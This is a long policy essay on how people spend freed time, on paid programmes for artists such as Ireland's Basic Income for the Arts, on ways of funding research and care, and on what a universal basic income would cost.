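The gloomiest diaries come from men aged 25 to 54 who neither have a job nor want one. In *What Do Prime-Age 'NILF' Men Do All Day* (NILF means "not in the labour force"), published by the Institute for Family Studies, Nicholas Eberstadt and Evan Abramsky examined diaries from 2015 to 2019. These men had almost seven and a half hours of leisure a day, nearly four more than employed men and over one more than unemployed men. They did fewer chores than unemployed men or employed women. Excluding students, who studied for nearly six hours a day, they spent more than five hours a day in front of screens.

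Eberstadt and Abramsky take this as a warning that a basic income would draw more men into the same life. But most of these men did not stop working because somebody gave them money. Brookings' *Caregiving, labor, job search, and leisure*, which uses similar diaries and also excludes students, concludes that the vast majority of the men probably have a health problem or disability that keeps them from working. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delving into the Reasons Why Some Prime-Age Men are Out of Work* found that health was the most common obstacle. Eberstadt and Abramsky themselves cite Krueger's finding that almost half of men outside the labour force took pain medication every day. A man with a bad back may watch television because he can do few other things comfortably, and a healthy man with a basic income would have more choices.

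Brookings found that women outside the labour force spent six hours a day on chores and care, while men outside it spent 2.8. In *How NEETs spend their time*, O'Rourke (2026) found that the difference was already present among 16- to 24-year-olds who were not working, studying or training. The young women spent 5.7 hours a day on care and the household and the young men 2.6, including time spent minding a child while doing something else. The young men had 7.8 hours of leisure a day and the young women 5.5, and games made up most of the gap.

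The young men also spent 7.8 hours a day alone, excluding sleep and personal care, compared with 4.6 for the women. A report by Congress's Joint Economic Committee quotes Krueger's estimate that men aged 25 to 54 who are outside the labour force spend nearly 30% of their time alone, compared with 18% for employed men of the same age. Loneliness may be a bigger problem than screens, since a man who spends three hours playing games with friends has had company.

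### Whether video games keep young men from working

Games might also cause joblessness. Among American men in their twenties who were not full-time students, the share who had not worked at all in the past year rose from 8% in 2000 to 15% in 2016, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Play Hard, Work Maybe*. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2017) asked in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* whether better games had made staying at home more attractive.

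The difficulty is that men who lose their jobs for other reasons also have more time to play. Aguiar and colleagues dealt with this by estimating how time on each activity normally changes when total leisure changes. In simplified form:

ln(gaming time) = a + β × ln(total leisure) + quality of games

If β is greater than 1, gaming is a "leisure luxury", meaning that its share of people's leisure grows as they get more leisure. If β is 2 and young men's leisure rises by 5%, their gaming should rise by about 10%. If it actually rises by 50%, the method attributes the other 40 percentage points or so to better games. Better games make an hour at home worth more, so some men will turn down hours of work they would previously have accepted at the same wage.

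On this reasoning, improvements in games and other recreational computing since 2004 reduced young men's working hours by 1.5% to 3%, or 36 to 72 minutes of a 40-hour week. The effect is small, but it amounts to 38% to 79% of the extra decline in young men's hours compared with older men's.

The study's weak point is its quality term, which includes everything that total leisure does not explain. Games may have improved, but it also became more acceptable for a man of 28 to play them. Young men's extra gaming largely replaced television and films, so they could have done it without giving up any work. The increase was concentrated among men living with their parents, and men leaving the workforce did not show a marked preference for games. Young men with poor job prospects could have moved back in with their parents and had more time to play as a result. The study provides reasonable evidence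 that entertainment can draw people away from paid work, but its estimate of the size of this effect depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with diaries.

### When the law shortened everyone's week

Laws that shorten the working week give people free time without the loss of money, and often of confidence, that comes with losing a job. Japan cut its standard week from 48 hours to 40 in stages between 1988 and 1997, and South Korea began cutting its own from 44 to 40 in 2004. Jungmin Lee, Daiji Kawaguchi and Daniel Hamermesh compared time diaries from before and after these cuts in *Aggregate Impacts of a Gift of Time* (2012). The freed hours went to leisure and personal care, and housework did not increase.

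In the American recession, by contrast, housework absorbed almost a third of the lost work hours. A likely reason is that a laid-off worker can save money by cooking at home and fixing her own car, while someone whose pay has held up can rest. Working hours in Japan and Korea had also been very long, so people may have needed the sleep.

It is less clear whether the reforms made people happier. Hamermesh, Kawaguchi and Lee later found signs that life satisfaction rose among the workers most affected. Robert Rudolf's *Work Shorter, Be Happier?* (2014) found that Koreans were more satisfied with their working hours but no more satisfied with their lives, perhaps because employers expected the same output in less time.

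France reduced its standard week from 39 hours to 35, starting with larger firms in 2000. In *Worktime Regulations and Spousal Labor Supply* (2014), Dominique Goux, Eric Maurin and Barbara Petrongolo found that affected employees worked about two hours less a week. Husbands also worked slightly less when their wives' employers adopted the shorter week, but wives did not respond to their husbands' reductions. The husbands apparently valued time off more when they could spend it with their wives.

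### Four-day weeks and six-hour days

Companies have since tested larger reductions, and OpenAI has called for trials of a 32-hour week. The best-known trial, in Britain in 2022, covered 61 companies and about 2,900 employees. Staff reported less stress and burnout, and fathers' time looking after children rose by 27%, compared with 13% for mothers. But the trial had no control group, and the companies had volunteered because they thought a four-day week would suit them.

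*Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek* (Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries that introduced a four-day week with a partial control group of 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. Burnout fell and job satisfaction and health improved at the organisations that made the change, with larger gains among people whose hours fell most. A German trial in 2024 also had a comparison group. Neither study assigned companies at random, and employees who wanted to keep the extra day off had a reason to give favourable answers.

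An older Swedish trial is stronger evidence on how people use the time, because researchers chose at random which public-sector workplaces would cut hours by a quarter on full pay. The 636 employees recorded their activities every half hour for a week at a time, over 18 months. Helena Schiller and colleagues (2018), in *Total Workload and Recovery in Relation to Worktime Reduction*, found that on workdays people did somewhat more housework, but their total paid and unpaid work still fell by about an hour. Most of that hour went to rest and other forms of recovery. They still worked every weekday, so they may have been catching up on rest that someone with seven free days would not need.

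### Health, money and company

In most of these studies, people spend the largest part of any time freed from work on rest and screens. In the American diaries, adults without children at home spend about half of it on television and sleep. People usually spend much less of it on care, learning and civic life, with parents the main exception. People in the cash trials also chose leisure over other uses of their time, so this pattern is not limited to people who have lost their jobs.

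These diaries do not show that people with free and comfortable lives would choose to be inactive. Poor health explains much of the inactivity of working-age men outside the labour force, though researchers have not established how much. Lack of money probably matters too, since television costs much less than a pottery class or a train journey to see friends. But money cannot be the whole explanation, because the Japanese, Korean and Swedish workers mostly kept their pay and still chose rest. The ten-hour gap between more and less educated men without jobs suggests that education matters as well, and schools could teach more people to take up music, sport or study for their own sake.

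Other people's schedules may be the hardest limit for an individual to overcome. Americans without jobs socialised for 32 minutes on an average weekday in 2025 and 55 minutes on a weekend day or holiday. They were just as free on weekdays, but their friends were at work. In *Time as a Network Good* (2014), Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found that unemployed Americans' mood improves at weekends almost as much as workers' does, largely because they spend more time with other people. Stevenson likewise argues that shared evenings and weekends have mattered for wellbeing, as well as total hours of leisure.

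In spring 2023, the Spanish city of Valencia arranged its public holidays to give about 360,000 workers the same four three-day weekends in a row. In surveys afterwards, people reported more exercise, reading and time with family and friends, while smokers and drinkers reported smoking and drinking more. There was no control group, and a month of long weekends feels like a holiday. If the whole city had every Monday off for years, some residents might well go back to watching television, but they would still have the day free at the same time as other people.

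## Programmes that pay artists

Most people in the diary studies spent much of their extra free time resting or watching television. Artists usually already know what they would do with more time, but many lack the money to do it. *How can artists make ends meet?* (Judah, 2026) reports that most British artists have salaried jobs alongside their art. Many spend weeks on grant applications, and one experienced artist put her chance of success at one in ten. Programmes that pay artists can therefore show how people who already have a demanding interest use an income, but they reveal little about people without such an interest.

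The economic case for these programmes is that many people benefit from art without paying for it. Passers-by enjoy a mural for free, and a successful songwriter may borrow from an experimental record that sold 200 copies. Markets therefore pay too little for some art. Critics usually object that most unsold art doesn't sell because few people want it, and that subsidies attract more people to an overcrowded profession.

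The economist David Throsby's 1994 model helps to show what the disagreement is about. As Noonan and Woronkowicz (2026), in *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model*, explain, Throsby assumed that artists enjoy making art and take other jobs mainly to cover their living costs. A simple version with invented figures looks like this:

art hours × $10 + other hours × $25 + payment = $2,500 a month

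Suppose a sculptor works 160 hours a month. Without a payment, she has to spend 60 of those hours in an office, which leaves 100 for sculpture. With a payment of $600 a month, she can cut her office work to 20 hours and spend 140 on sculpture. Her earnings fall by $600, so her total income stays the same. Society loses 40 hours of office work worth $25 an hour and gains 40 hours of sculpture for which buyers would pay $10 an hour. The exchange is worthwhile if her own satisfaction and the benefit to people who enjoy her work for free are together worth more than $15 an hour. If a machine could do the office work just as cheaply, society would lose very little when she left, and the objection would be much weaker.

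### Ireland's lottery

Ireland ran a randomised trial of a basic income for artists from August 2022 to February 2026. The government picked 2,000 people at random from about 8,000 eligible artists and arts workers and paid them €325 a week (Baker 2026, *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts*). About 1,000 others formed a control group and received a small fee for answering surveys. The weekly payment was taxable, but recipients could spend it on anything and did not have to produce art.

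After two years, recipients were spending 11 more hours a week than the control group on their creative practice, including 5.3 more making work and 2.9 more on research and experiments, according to Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025). They spent about 3.5 fewer hours on jobs outside the arts, so most of the extra time must have come from leisure or other activities. The low-income Americans in the OpenResearch trial, by contrast, used their payments mainly to have more leisure time.

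Part of the difference arose because some members of the control group stopped doing arts work. The share of the group who had done none in the past six months rose from 6% to 13.5% over two years, while among recipients it stayed between 4% and 5.5%. Recipients also completed 3.9 more works in six months. The payment did not affect the price of commissions or how likely artists were to work unpaid, according to the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts*. The evaluators counted works without judging their quality, so the trial cannot show whether the public wanted the additional art.

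The payment also improved wellbeing. In October 2024, 54% of recipients reported feeling downhearted or depressed, compared with 75% of the control group. The evaluators estimated the payment's effect at 15 percentage points, less than the 21-point gap between the groups. Almost 30% of recipients still could not afford two or more basic items, down from over 56% of participants at the start but above the national rate of 15.7%.

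These results are based on artists' own reports, made while the government was deciding whether to continue the scheme, so recipients had a reason to emphasise how much art they were making. Members of the control group may also have been disappointed at losing the draw. But because recipients were selected at random, they are unlikely to have been more dedicated to begin with.

### How the government valued the benefits

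Ministers have publicised a return of €1.39 for every €1 spent. The figure comes from the consultancy Alma Economics, whose estimates appear in Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*. The benefits over three years were:

| Benefit, 2023 to 2025 | € million |
|---|---|
| Better wellbeing among recipients | 79.9 |
| Value to audiences | 16.9 |
| Extra income from art | 21.8 |
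| Income lost from other jobs | −19.2 |
| Tax on the change in income | 0.9 |
| Total | 100.4 |

The scheme's yearly costs add up to €114.3 million, although the same press release also gives a total of €105 million. Subtracting €35.7 million in tax and €6.5 million in lower welfare payments leaves a net cost of €72.0 million. Dividing 100.4 by 72.0 gives 1.39.

About 80% of the €1.39 benefit per euro is the estimated value of recipients' improved wellbeing, around €13,300 per person per year, so the state did not get €1.39 back in cash. Without the wellbeing estimate, the return would be 28 cents per euro. Analysts can put a price on wellbeing, for example by estimating how much extra income would improve someone's life by the same amount, but the result depends heavily on the method. The audience figure comes from estimates of what people would pay to take part in cultural activities.

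Improving wellbeing is a good reason to give people money but not a reason to choose artists, because low-paid care workers might gain just as much from €325 a week. The published tables also do not subtract any loss of wellbeing among the taxpayers who funded the scheme. The case for choosing artists rests on the €16.9 million benefit to audiences and on anything the analysis missed, such as a novel that a recipient finishes in 2028.

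### A permanent scheme with temporary places

The government made the scheme permanent in its October 2025 budget. A consultation had attracted 17,000 responses, 97% of them in favour, though people who respond to a consultation on arts funding are unlikely to be typical voters. The government kept the lottery for choosing recipients although, according to RTÉ's *How Basic Income for the Arts scheme is a win for all*, only 14% of respondents wanted to keep it, while 47% preferred selection by economic need and 37.5% by merit or track record.

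The 2026 terms are stricter in other ways. The pilot accepted some arts workers who were not artists, but the Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application* restrict the new scheme to professional artists and exclude "amateur or aspiring artists". Most applicants need three proofs of professional practice, such as a grant, a published review or membership of a recognised association. The scheme reserves up to 100 places for recent graduates. Officials audit recipients every year and may demand the money back from anyone who no longer qualifies. Artists can receive the payment for only three years in any six.

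More than 10,000 people applied for 2,000 places. By early December 2026, officials had selected only 1,247 artists. They had rejected 150 of 166 appeals and had not yet decided the other 16. Some artists will have to wait until 2027 to be paid (The Irish Times, *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding*, 2026), although the government has promised to backdate payments to September. Baker, who writes for a network that campaigns for basic income, complains that the permanent scheme is as temporary for each recipient as the pilot was.

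The time limit matters for people who reorganise their lives around the payment. McVeigh (2025), in *Ireland's Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success*, interviewed Elinor O'Donovan, a visual artist who had worked part-time as a receptionist. The payment let her become a full-time artist and start a pension, but as the pilot neared its end she expected to need another job. Recipients of the new scheme will at least get three months of reduced payments before the money stops.

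### Paying for works, hours or need

The Dutch BKR scheme, which ran in various forms from 1949 to 1987, gave an income to artists who could not live on their sales and required them to give works to public authorities in return. Local committees decided which artists qualified and which works to accept. The number of places was not fixed, so participation grew from a few hundred artists to more than 3,000 by the early 1980s. Officials ended up with hundreds of thousands of works, far more than public buildings could display, and later returned many of them to the artists or gave them away.

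In France, performers and technicians on short contracts qualify for special unemployment benefits if they work 507 hours in twelve months. Around 120,000 people draw these benefits, which cost roughly €1 billion a year more than the sector pays in contributions, or about €8,000 per recipient. Workers and employers in other industries cover the difference through the general insurance fund. Because recipients must first be hired, the scheme is less open to the criticism that it funds work nobody wants. But it doesn't help painters or novelists who work alone, and some broadcasters have used it to keep regular staff on successive short contracts. Attempts to tighten the rules have met fierce resistance, including strikes that forced the cancellation of the Avignon festival in 2003.

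The Federal Art Project, part of the American New Deal, gave artists public jobs from 1935 to 1943. It mainly hired those who qualified for poor relief, and supervisors assessed their skill. The artists, who included Jackson Pollock, painted murals for schools and hospitals, designed posters, taught classes and produced more than 100,000 paintings. Typical pay in New York was about $24 a week. Congress reduced its support from 1939, and the project closed once the war had created other jobs. Officials then sold bales of leftover canvases by the pound. The murals and classes fared better, probably because institutions had asked for them.

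Recent American programmes no longer require artists to produce work in return for payment. In New York State, private foundations paid 2,400 artists on low incomes $1,000 a month for 18 months, ending in March 2024. Noonan and Woronkowicz compared them with unsuccessful applicants. Recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on art and 2.4 fewer on jobs outside the arts, which fits Throsby's model. Relative to the size of the payment, the increase is close to the 5.3 extra hours that Irish recipients spent making work. Earnings from non-arts jobs fell by about $3,700 a year. The estimated fall in arts earnings was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. About 56% of recipients but only 23% of the control group answered the survey, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers' statistical adjustments missed.

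| Programme | Who decides who is an artist | What artists must deliver | Cost per person | What ended or sustained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, since 2022 | Officials, using professional proofs since 2026; then a lottery | Surveys and, since 2026, evidence of active practice | €16,900 a year before tax | Good results and broad support after the pandemic |
| Dutch BKR, 1949–1987 | Local committees | Works of art | A modest living, varying by artist | Rising cost and full stores |
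| French unemployment insurance | Employers who hire them | 507 hours of work in a year | About €8,000 a year, net | Strong unions and money from other industries |
| Federal Art Project, 1935–1943 | Relief officials and supervisors | Art or teaching | About $1,240 a year in New York wages | Political opposition and wartime jobs |
| New York, 2022–2024 | Artists hired as reviewers, who checked people already drawn in a weighted lottery | Nothing | $18,000 in total | The foundations had funded only 18 months |

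### Artists' earnings and generative AI

Generative AI may increase the need for such programmes, although evidence on artists' earnings is patchy. In a University of Cambridge survey published in 2025, 39% of British novelists said the technology had already reduced their income. Novelists cannot always know why their sales or commissions fell, and those who felt harmed may have been more likely to respond. Meanwhile, royalties collected worldwide for songwriters, film-makers and other creators grew by almost 7% in 2024, to about €14 billion, according to a 2025 report by CISAC, which represents the societies that collect them.

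These figures are compatible because royalties mostly reward works that already have an audience, whereas AI competes most directly for routine new commissions. AI-generated tracks still make up very little of the listening on Deezer, so an established band may lose little while an illustrator who designs packaging loses her main clients. Many artists use such commissions to fund work they care about more. In the sculptor's example, if pay for art fell from $10 to $5 an hour, she could spend only 75 hours a month on it instead of 100.

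AI also makes some ways of distributing money less practical. A scheme like the BKR that paid for finished works would struggle if an applicant could generate a hundred images in a morning. Ireland bans AI from its application forms, and Judah worries that British funders may end up using AI to sort AI-written applications.

### If many more people became artists

All these programmes served a small profession, and the hardest design problem would come if people who had lost other jobs took up art in large numbers. Ireland has about 2.8 million people in work. If 5% of them became artists and the state paid each one €325 a week, this would cost about €2.4 billion a year before tax. *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027* (Casey, 2026) reports €34.4 million for next year's scheme. If the government kept to 2,000 places instead, only one in seventy of these new artists would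 get a place.

Open entry therefore makes costs hard to control, as the Dutch discovered. Selecting by merit controls costs but makes artists compete for the approval of juries, galleries and professional bodies. Norway gives established artists grants lasting up to ten years, and Judah reports that migrant artists complain the system favours members of particular associations. An artist whom such a scheme rejects loses an income and a sign that others take her work seriously, so she depends on one institution for money and recognition, much as people now depend on employers.

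A lottery avoids some of this, since losing a random draw is no judgement on anyone's talent. But Ireland holds its draw only after deciding who is a professional. A laid-off accountant who starts painting at 50 would probably be turned away as an amateur, even though a society with fewer jobs would need to find a place for people like him. New York's rules were less strict, because people could qualify by contributing to their community without having sold anything, and reviewers did not judge quality. Extending that approach to everyone who wanted to make art would bring back the problem of cost.

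Governments could avoid deciding who is an artist by giving everyone a basic income, then using smaller competitive grants to fund studios, materials and ambitious projects. People would still compete for prestige, but those who lost could still pay their rent. An accountant could paint for years, even if his work was poor, without convincing an official that he was a professional artist, though he would still have to find an audience.

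## Paying for research, care and civic work outside the market

Basic research and family care usually benefit somebody, but it is hard to get those people to pay. A mathematician cannot charge the engineers who use her theorem forty years later, and a company that pays for basic research cannot easily stop its rivals from learning the results. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators, even with patents, had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, while most of the rest went to consumers. Companies therefore do less research than would be worthwhile for society.

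Markets underpay care for several reasons. Small children and people with dementia need it most and can rarely pay for it themselves. Future employers and taxpayers gain when a child grows up healthy and educated, but they don't pay the carers for that benefit. Many carers also act out of love and would carry on without pay. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that prices may become an even poorer guide to social value once machines do most intellectual work, and lists care among the things that might stay scarce. But scarcity would raise carers' pay only if the people who needed care could pay for it.

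### Grants, fellowships, prizes and block funding

Governments and charities pay for research in four main ways. Scientists apply for competitive grants by proposing projects, which a panel of other scientists compares. A fellowship pays a researcher for several years and usually lets them change direction. A prize goes to whoever solves a stated problem. The funder doesn't pay for failed attempts, but only people who can finance their own attempts can compete. Block funding goes to a university, which decides how to spend it. Research England, which distributes block funding to English universities, was still reviewing it in November 2026 (Salmon and Coe, 2026, *A suite of changes to Research England funding, unpacked*).

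Funders have rarely compared these methods experimentally. UKRI's *Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants* (2025) includes a project that will use randomised trials to compare prize structures.

Competitive grants attract the most criticism, partly because applying takes up so much of scientists' time. *How much would each researcher receive* (Vaesen and Katzav, 2017) cites an estimate that Australian researchers spent about 400 years of working time in 2012 on unsuccessful proposals to a single funder. The results also depend on who happens to review a proposal. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a reanalysis of 2,705 Australian applications. Only 9% would have won funding whichever reviewers had scored them, and 59% of the successful ones would sometimes have lost.

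### Funding people for longer

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared scientists who were funded as individuals with scientists who were funded for particular projects. In the period they studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, appointed biomedical researchers for renewable five-year terms (now seven years), let them change topic and tolerated early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, mostly paid for specific projects over shorter periods and was less forgiving when deciding on renewals.

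The study followed 73 Hughes investigators and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. It gave more weight to the NIH scientists whose earlier records most resembled those of the Hughes investigators. After their appointment, the Hughes investigators published about 39% more papers than the comparison group and nearly twice as many papers in the most cited 1%. They also moved further from their earlier topics and published more papers that attracted little attention, as one would expect if security had encouraged them to take risks.

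The study's weakness is that Hughes picks people it expects to do exceptional work. Its selectors can read confidential letters and hear about unpublished results, which don't appear in a publication record. A scientist close to a discovery might therefore be more likely to be appointed, and would have published the discovery anyway. Hughes investigators also receive generous funding and prestige, which help them recruit good students. Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work, but it comes from a tiny elite and cannot separate the effect of patient funding from the effect of more money.

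### Equal shares for every researcher

A government could avoid selection altogether by dividing its grant money equally. Vaesen and Katzav calculated what each member of a university's faculty would receive, assuming that universities kept paying faculty salaries:

five-year share = 5 × competitive funding per year ÷ number of faculty

For the United States, this is 5 × $38.14 billion ÷ 317,925, or about $599,000. The last column below shows how much would remain after each person employed the current average number of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

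| Country | Five-year share | Left for travel and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | $507,000 | $160,000 |
| United States | $599,000 | $418,000 |
| United Kingdom | $364,000 | $143,000 to $227,000 |

The data date from 2011 to 2014. The British figure also includes block funding, some of which universities probably already spend on salaries, so Vaesen and Katzav accept that equal shares might be too small in Britain. For the Netherlands, they also calculated shares that varied by field, from $290,000 in cheap subjects to $715,000 in expensive ones. Vaesen acknowledged to Times Higher Education that nobody could lead a project with ten or more doctoral students under such a scheme, but he saw no harm in that.

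*A Radical Proposal for Funding Science* (Marginal Revolution, 2022) describes a more generous American version, which would divide about $120 billion a year among some 250,000 faculty, or $480,000 each. That is four times Vaesen and Katzav's yearly figure, because the plan divides far more federal money among fewer people.

Both calculations assume a fixed number of qualified researchers. If many people who had lost other jobs wanted to do research, the government would have to turn most of them away or cut everyone's share, as it would with artists.

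### Letting scientists pass money on

Equal division gives a brilliant scientist no more than a mediocre one. Bollen, Crandall and colleagues (2013), in *Collective allocation of science funding*, proposed to correct this by making every scientist give part of her money to others:

this year's funds = base payment + gifts received from last year's funds

In their example, each scientist receives a base of $100,000 and must pass on half of their total funding. A scientist who receives another $200,000 in gifts has $300,000, so she spends $150,000 and gives away the rest. A scientist who receives no gifts can still spend $50,000. Nobody writes a proposal, and popular scientists gain influence over where the money goes next.

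Bollen and colleagues tested the idea by simulating about 868,000 authors who gave money to the people they cited. The overall distribution was similar to that of actual American funding, with a few people receiving a great deal. But the correlation with individual scientists' real grants was only 0.27, so the simulation accounted for about 7% of the variation in those grants. The mismatch may arise because panels are funding the wrong people, but a simulation based on citations cannot show that this system would choose better ones.

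Scientists might also give to friends or trade donations. Bollen and colleagues suggest banning donations to close collaborators and keeping donations confidential, though confidentiality would also make it harder for outsiders to spot groups of scientists who fund each other. According to Resource (2016), the Dutch government accepted a motion to experiment with new ways of allocating funds, and the motion's sponsor cited this system as a model.

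### Grant lotteries

Funders have made more use of lotteries. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argued that panels should identify good proposals and then draw lots among them, since reviewers cannot reliably rank the best ones. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists several funders that have used such lotteries, including the British Academy and New Zealand's Health Research Council.

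After the British Academy introduced a draw for small grants in 2022, applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round, and roughly 60% passed the quality threshold. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Their share of applications also rose six points, from 13% to 19%, so the main change was in who applied. Other things may also have changed after 2022. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it does not yet know how the research turned out.

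A German foundation that funds innovation in university teaching held a lottery before peer review. In 2024, 5,792 eligible applicants submitted short outlines, 500 were drawn to write full proposals, and 152 received funding. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* that applying, reviewing and administration cost €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. Women's share of awards rose from 38% to about 47%. But the 38% came from a single earlier round run on a first-come, first-served basis, which may have disadvantaged people with less free time. The statistical tests also checked only for an increase, and the result for awards would not have been significant at the usual 5% level if they had also checked for a decrease. Applicants were almost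 evenly split over whether they preferred this method or ordinary review.

Neither programme shows whether lotteries lead to better research. In principle, a draw among good proposals is also a randomised trial of the effect of funding. New Zealand's scheme allowed such a test, which followed 88 researchers for almost four years. HERC reports that one of the investigators called the results inconclusive. They were compatible with funding having reduced publications by a third or increased them by more than a third.

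The usual objection to funding lotteries is that a weaker proposal can beat a clearly stronger one. Wang found some support for this in 10,625 papers rejected by a computer-science conference. Those with the highest average review scores later attracted more citations than a random draw would have. But reviewers were judging finished papers, which should be easier than predicting whether a project will work, and the draw included papers that a funder's quality threshold would have removed. A lottery limited to proposals that reviewers can barely tell apart would lose much less by choosing at random.

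### What public money buys when AI does the research

All these schemes assume that people do the research. If AI systems do much of it, the best way to allocate money depends on what the public is paying for.

Governments that mainly want results from research have reason to spend more on computers and laboratories and less on salaries. In November 2025, the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to build AI systems for American science, and promised to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment" in research. A government with this aim would fund human researchers only while they contributed to the results. They might contribute for some time, since Ruan points out that better predictions still have to be tested, and an AI system can propose a drug in an afternoon, but testing it on patients takes years.

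The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in July 2025 that more output could slow science down. The number of papers had grown enormously without a matching increase in progress, and they compared using AI to produce still more to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at the tollbooth. They thought science was held back partly by limits on people's ability to understand and check the work. The same month, NIH announced that it would limit scientists to six grant applications a year and reject those substantially written by AI, after one researcher had submitted more than forty in a single round.

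Public money could therefore pay for oversight. A government deciding whether to approve an AI-designed vaccine needs experts who can evaluate it without relying on the company that sells it. Those experts probably have to learn by doing some research themselves, even if a machine could do it better. Someone also has to decide which diseases or questions to study first. These are strong reasons to keep some human researchers, but they might justify far fewer than universities employ today, especially if AI systems become good at checking one another.

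If understanding is valuable in itself, public money could support many more people. Mathematicians who expect machines to prove theorems before they do may still want to understand the proofs, and a society could pay them for that, much as Ireland pays artists. But if the benefit goes mainly to the researchers, it is hard to justify paying them before people who would rather garden.

The right kind of funding depends on which of these purposes it serves. Prizes suit a government that only wants results, whether a person or a machine produces them. Long fellowships and block funding suit oversight, because expertise takes years to build. If the aim is to let people do research for its own sake, an equal share or a basic income makes more sense than having a panel judge their chances of success.

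### Pension credits for carers

AI may take over less care work than research, but most existing payments for family care are small. Britain protects some carers' pensions with credits that count the same as paid contributions. The credits are available to parents who claim Child Benefit for a child under 12 and to people who spend at least 20 hours a week caring for someone with a disability. A full state pension takes 35 years of contributions or credits and pays £241.30 a week in 2026–27, so one extra year is worth about £6.90 a week from pension age. Carers get no income from the credits before then, and those who already have 35 years gain nothing.

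Germany is more generous to parents. It generally credits three years of contributions per child at roughly the average wage, which adds about €120 a month to a pension. Officials can check a birth certificate far more easily than hours of care, but the certificate doesn't show how much care a parent gave.

### Atkinson's participation income

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a much broader scheme in 1996 and again in his 2015 book *Inequality*: a participation income for everyone who makes a recognised contribution to society. Paid work, looking for a job, studying, caring for someone and approved volunteering would all count, and people could combine these to reach about 35 hours a week. Pensioners and people too ill to take part would also qualify. Atkinson thought voters would accept this more readily than a basic income, which also goes to people who do nothing for anyone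 else.

A 57-year-old former bookkeeper might help her mother for 15 hours a week, mind her grandson for 10 and paint for another 10. She would meet a 35-hour requirement only if painting counted. Officials would also have to decide whether to count hours when her mother is asleep, and whether the grandson's parents could have looked after him themselves. To check her claim, they might ask for a diary, a doctor's letter and a home visit.

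The cost of such checks depends on how many people have jobs. The table uses invented figures for a town of 10,000 adults and a payment of £100 a week. It assumes that officials can confirm jobs, pensions and college places from existing records for £5 a year per person, while carers and volunteers need personal checks that cost £120.

| | Most adults have jobs | Few adults have jobs |
|---|---|---|
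| People confirmed from records | 8,500 | 4,000 |
| People checked personally | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Yearly cost of checking | £222,500 | £740,000 |
| People wrongly refused, at 5% of personal checks | 75 | 300 |

Even the higher cost is only 1.4% of what the payments would cost if everyone qualified. If the checks correctly excluded 200 people, they would save £1.04 million, which is more than they cost in either case. Cost alone is therefore a weak argument against participation income, although these figures leave out the hours claimants would spend filling in forms. The mistakes are a stronger objection, because their number quadruples as jobs disappear and each one costs somebody £5,200 a year that she may have no other way to earn.

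Supporters of basic income also object that the checks are intrusive and arbitrary. Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton argued in 2007 that a participation income could not avoid this problem. If officials accept almost any activity, the checks serve little purpose because they exclude hardly anyone. Strict officials will pry into family life and turn away people whose contributions are real but hard to document, including some who are too depressed to do the paperwork.

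Britain's Carer's Allowance pays about £86 a week for at least 35 hours of care, but carers who earn even slightly more than a weekly limit lose the whole payment. Officials have demanded thousands of pounds back from people who did not realise they had exceeded the limit. An independent review in November 2025 blamed unclear official guidance for many of these debts.

Conditions may still have some value to the people who meet them. Participants in Marienthal's job guarantee felt more respected, and a carer might prefer a payment that recognises her work to one that everybody gets. Yet Finland's unemployed seemed happier when officials stopped checking on them. A government could get some of both benefits by paying everyone a basic income and adding a supplement for carers, so a carer would lose only the supplement if a mistake were made.

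### Paid civic service

Civic service is easier to verify because an organisation supervises it. Since 2011, Germany's federal volunteer service has placed adults of any age in hospitals, care homes, nature reserves and sports clubs, usually for a year. People over 27 can serve part-time. Hosts can pay volunteers pocket money, capped at under €700 a month, which is too little to live on but could supplement a basic income.

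Chan and colleagues recommend civic roles as one way to replace the non-financial benefits of jobs. It is uncertain whether small payments would make these roles feel like real work. Rohingya refugees benefited from doing a survey for a wage and gained almost nothing from doing it unpaid, but nobody offered them a token payment.

Participants also depend on the government that pays them. In April 2025 the US government abruptly cancelled almost $400 million in grants for AmeriCorps, its national service programme, and ended the placements of tens of thousands of people. A court later restored some of the funding. The number of places also depends on how much useful work hosts have. A care home may always want someone to sit and talk with its residents, but a nature reserve may not need volunteers if robots clear its paths.

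## What a universal payment costs and which taxes could fund it

Many of the schemes for artists, researchers and carers would work better on top of a basic income, but a basic income would cost far more than the schemes. Ireland can pay 2,000 artists out of its arts budget, while a payment to everyone would need at least one very large tax.

### The cost of $1,000 a month

If a tax on income from capital paid for everything, the rate would have to be:

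tax rate = b × N ÷ (k × Y)

Here b is the yearly payment per person, N is the population, Y is national income and k is capital's share of that income. The United States has about 342 million people and a GDP of roughly $32 trillion. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost $4.1 trillion a year, or almost 13% of GDP. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts capital's share of output at about a third, which comes to $10.7 trillion. The tax rate on capital income would therefore be about 38%, or 30% if only adults received the payment.

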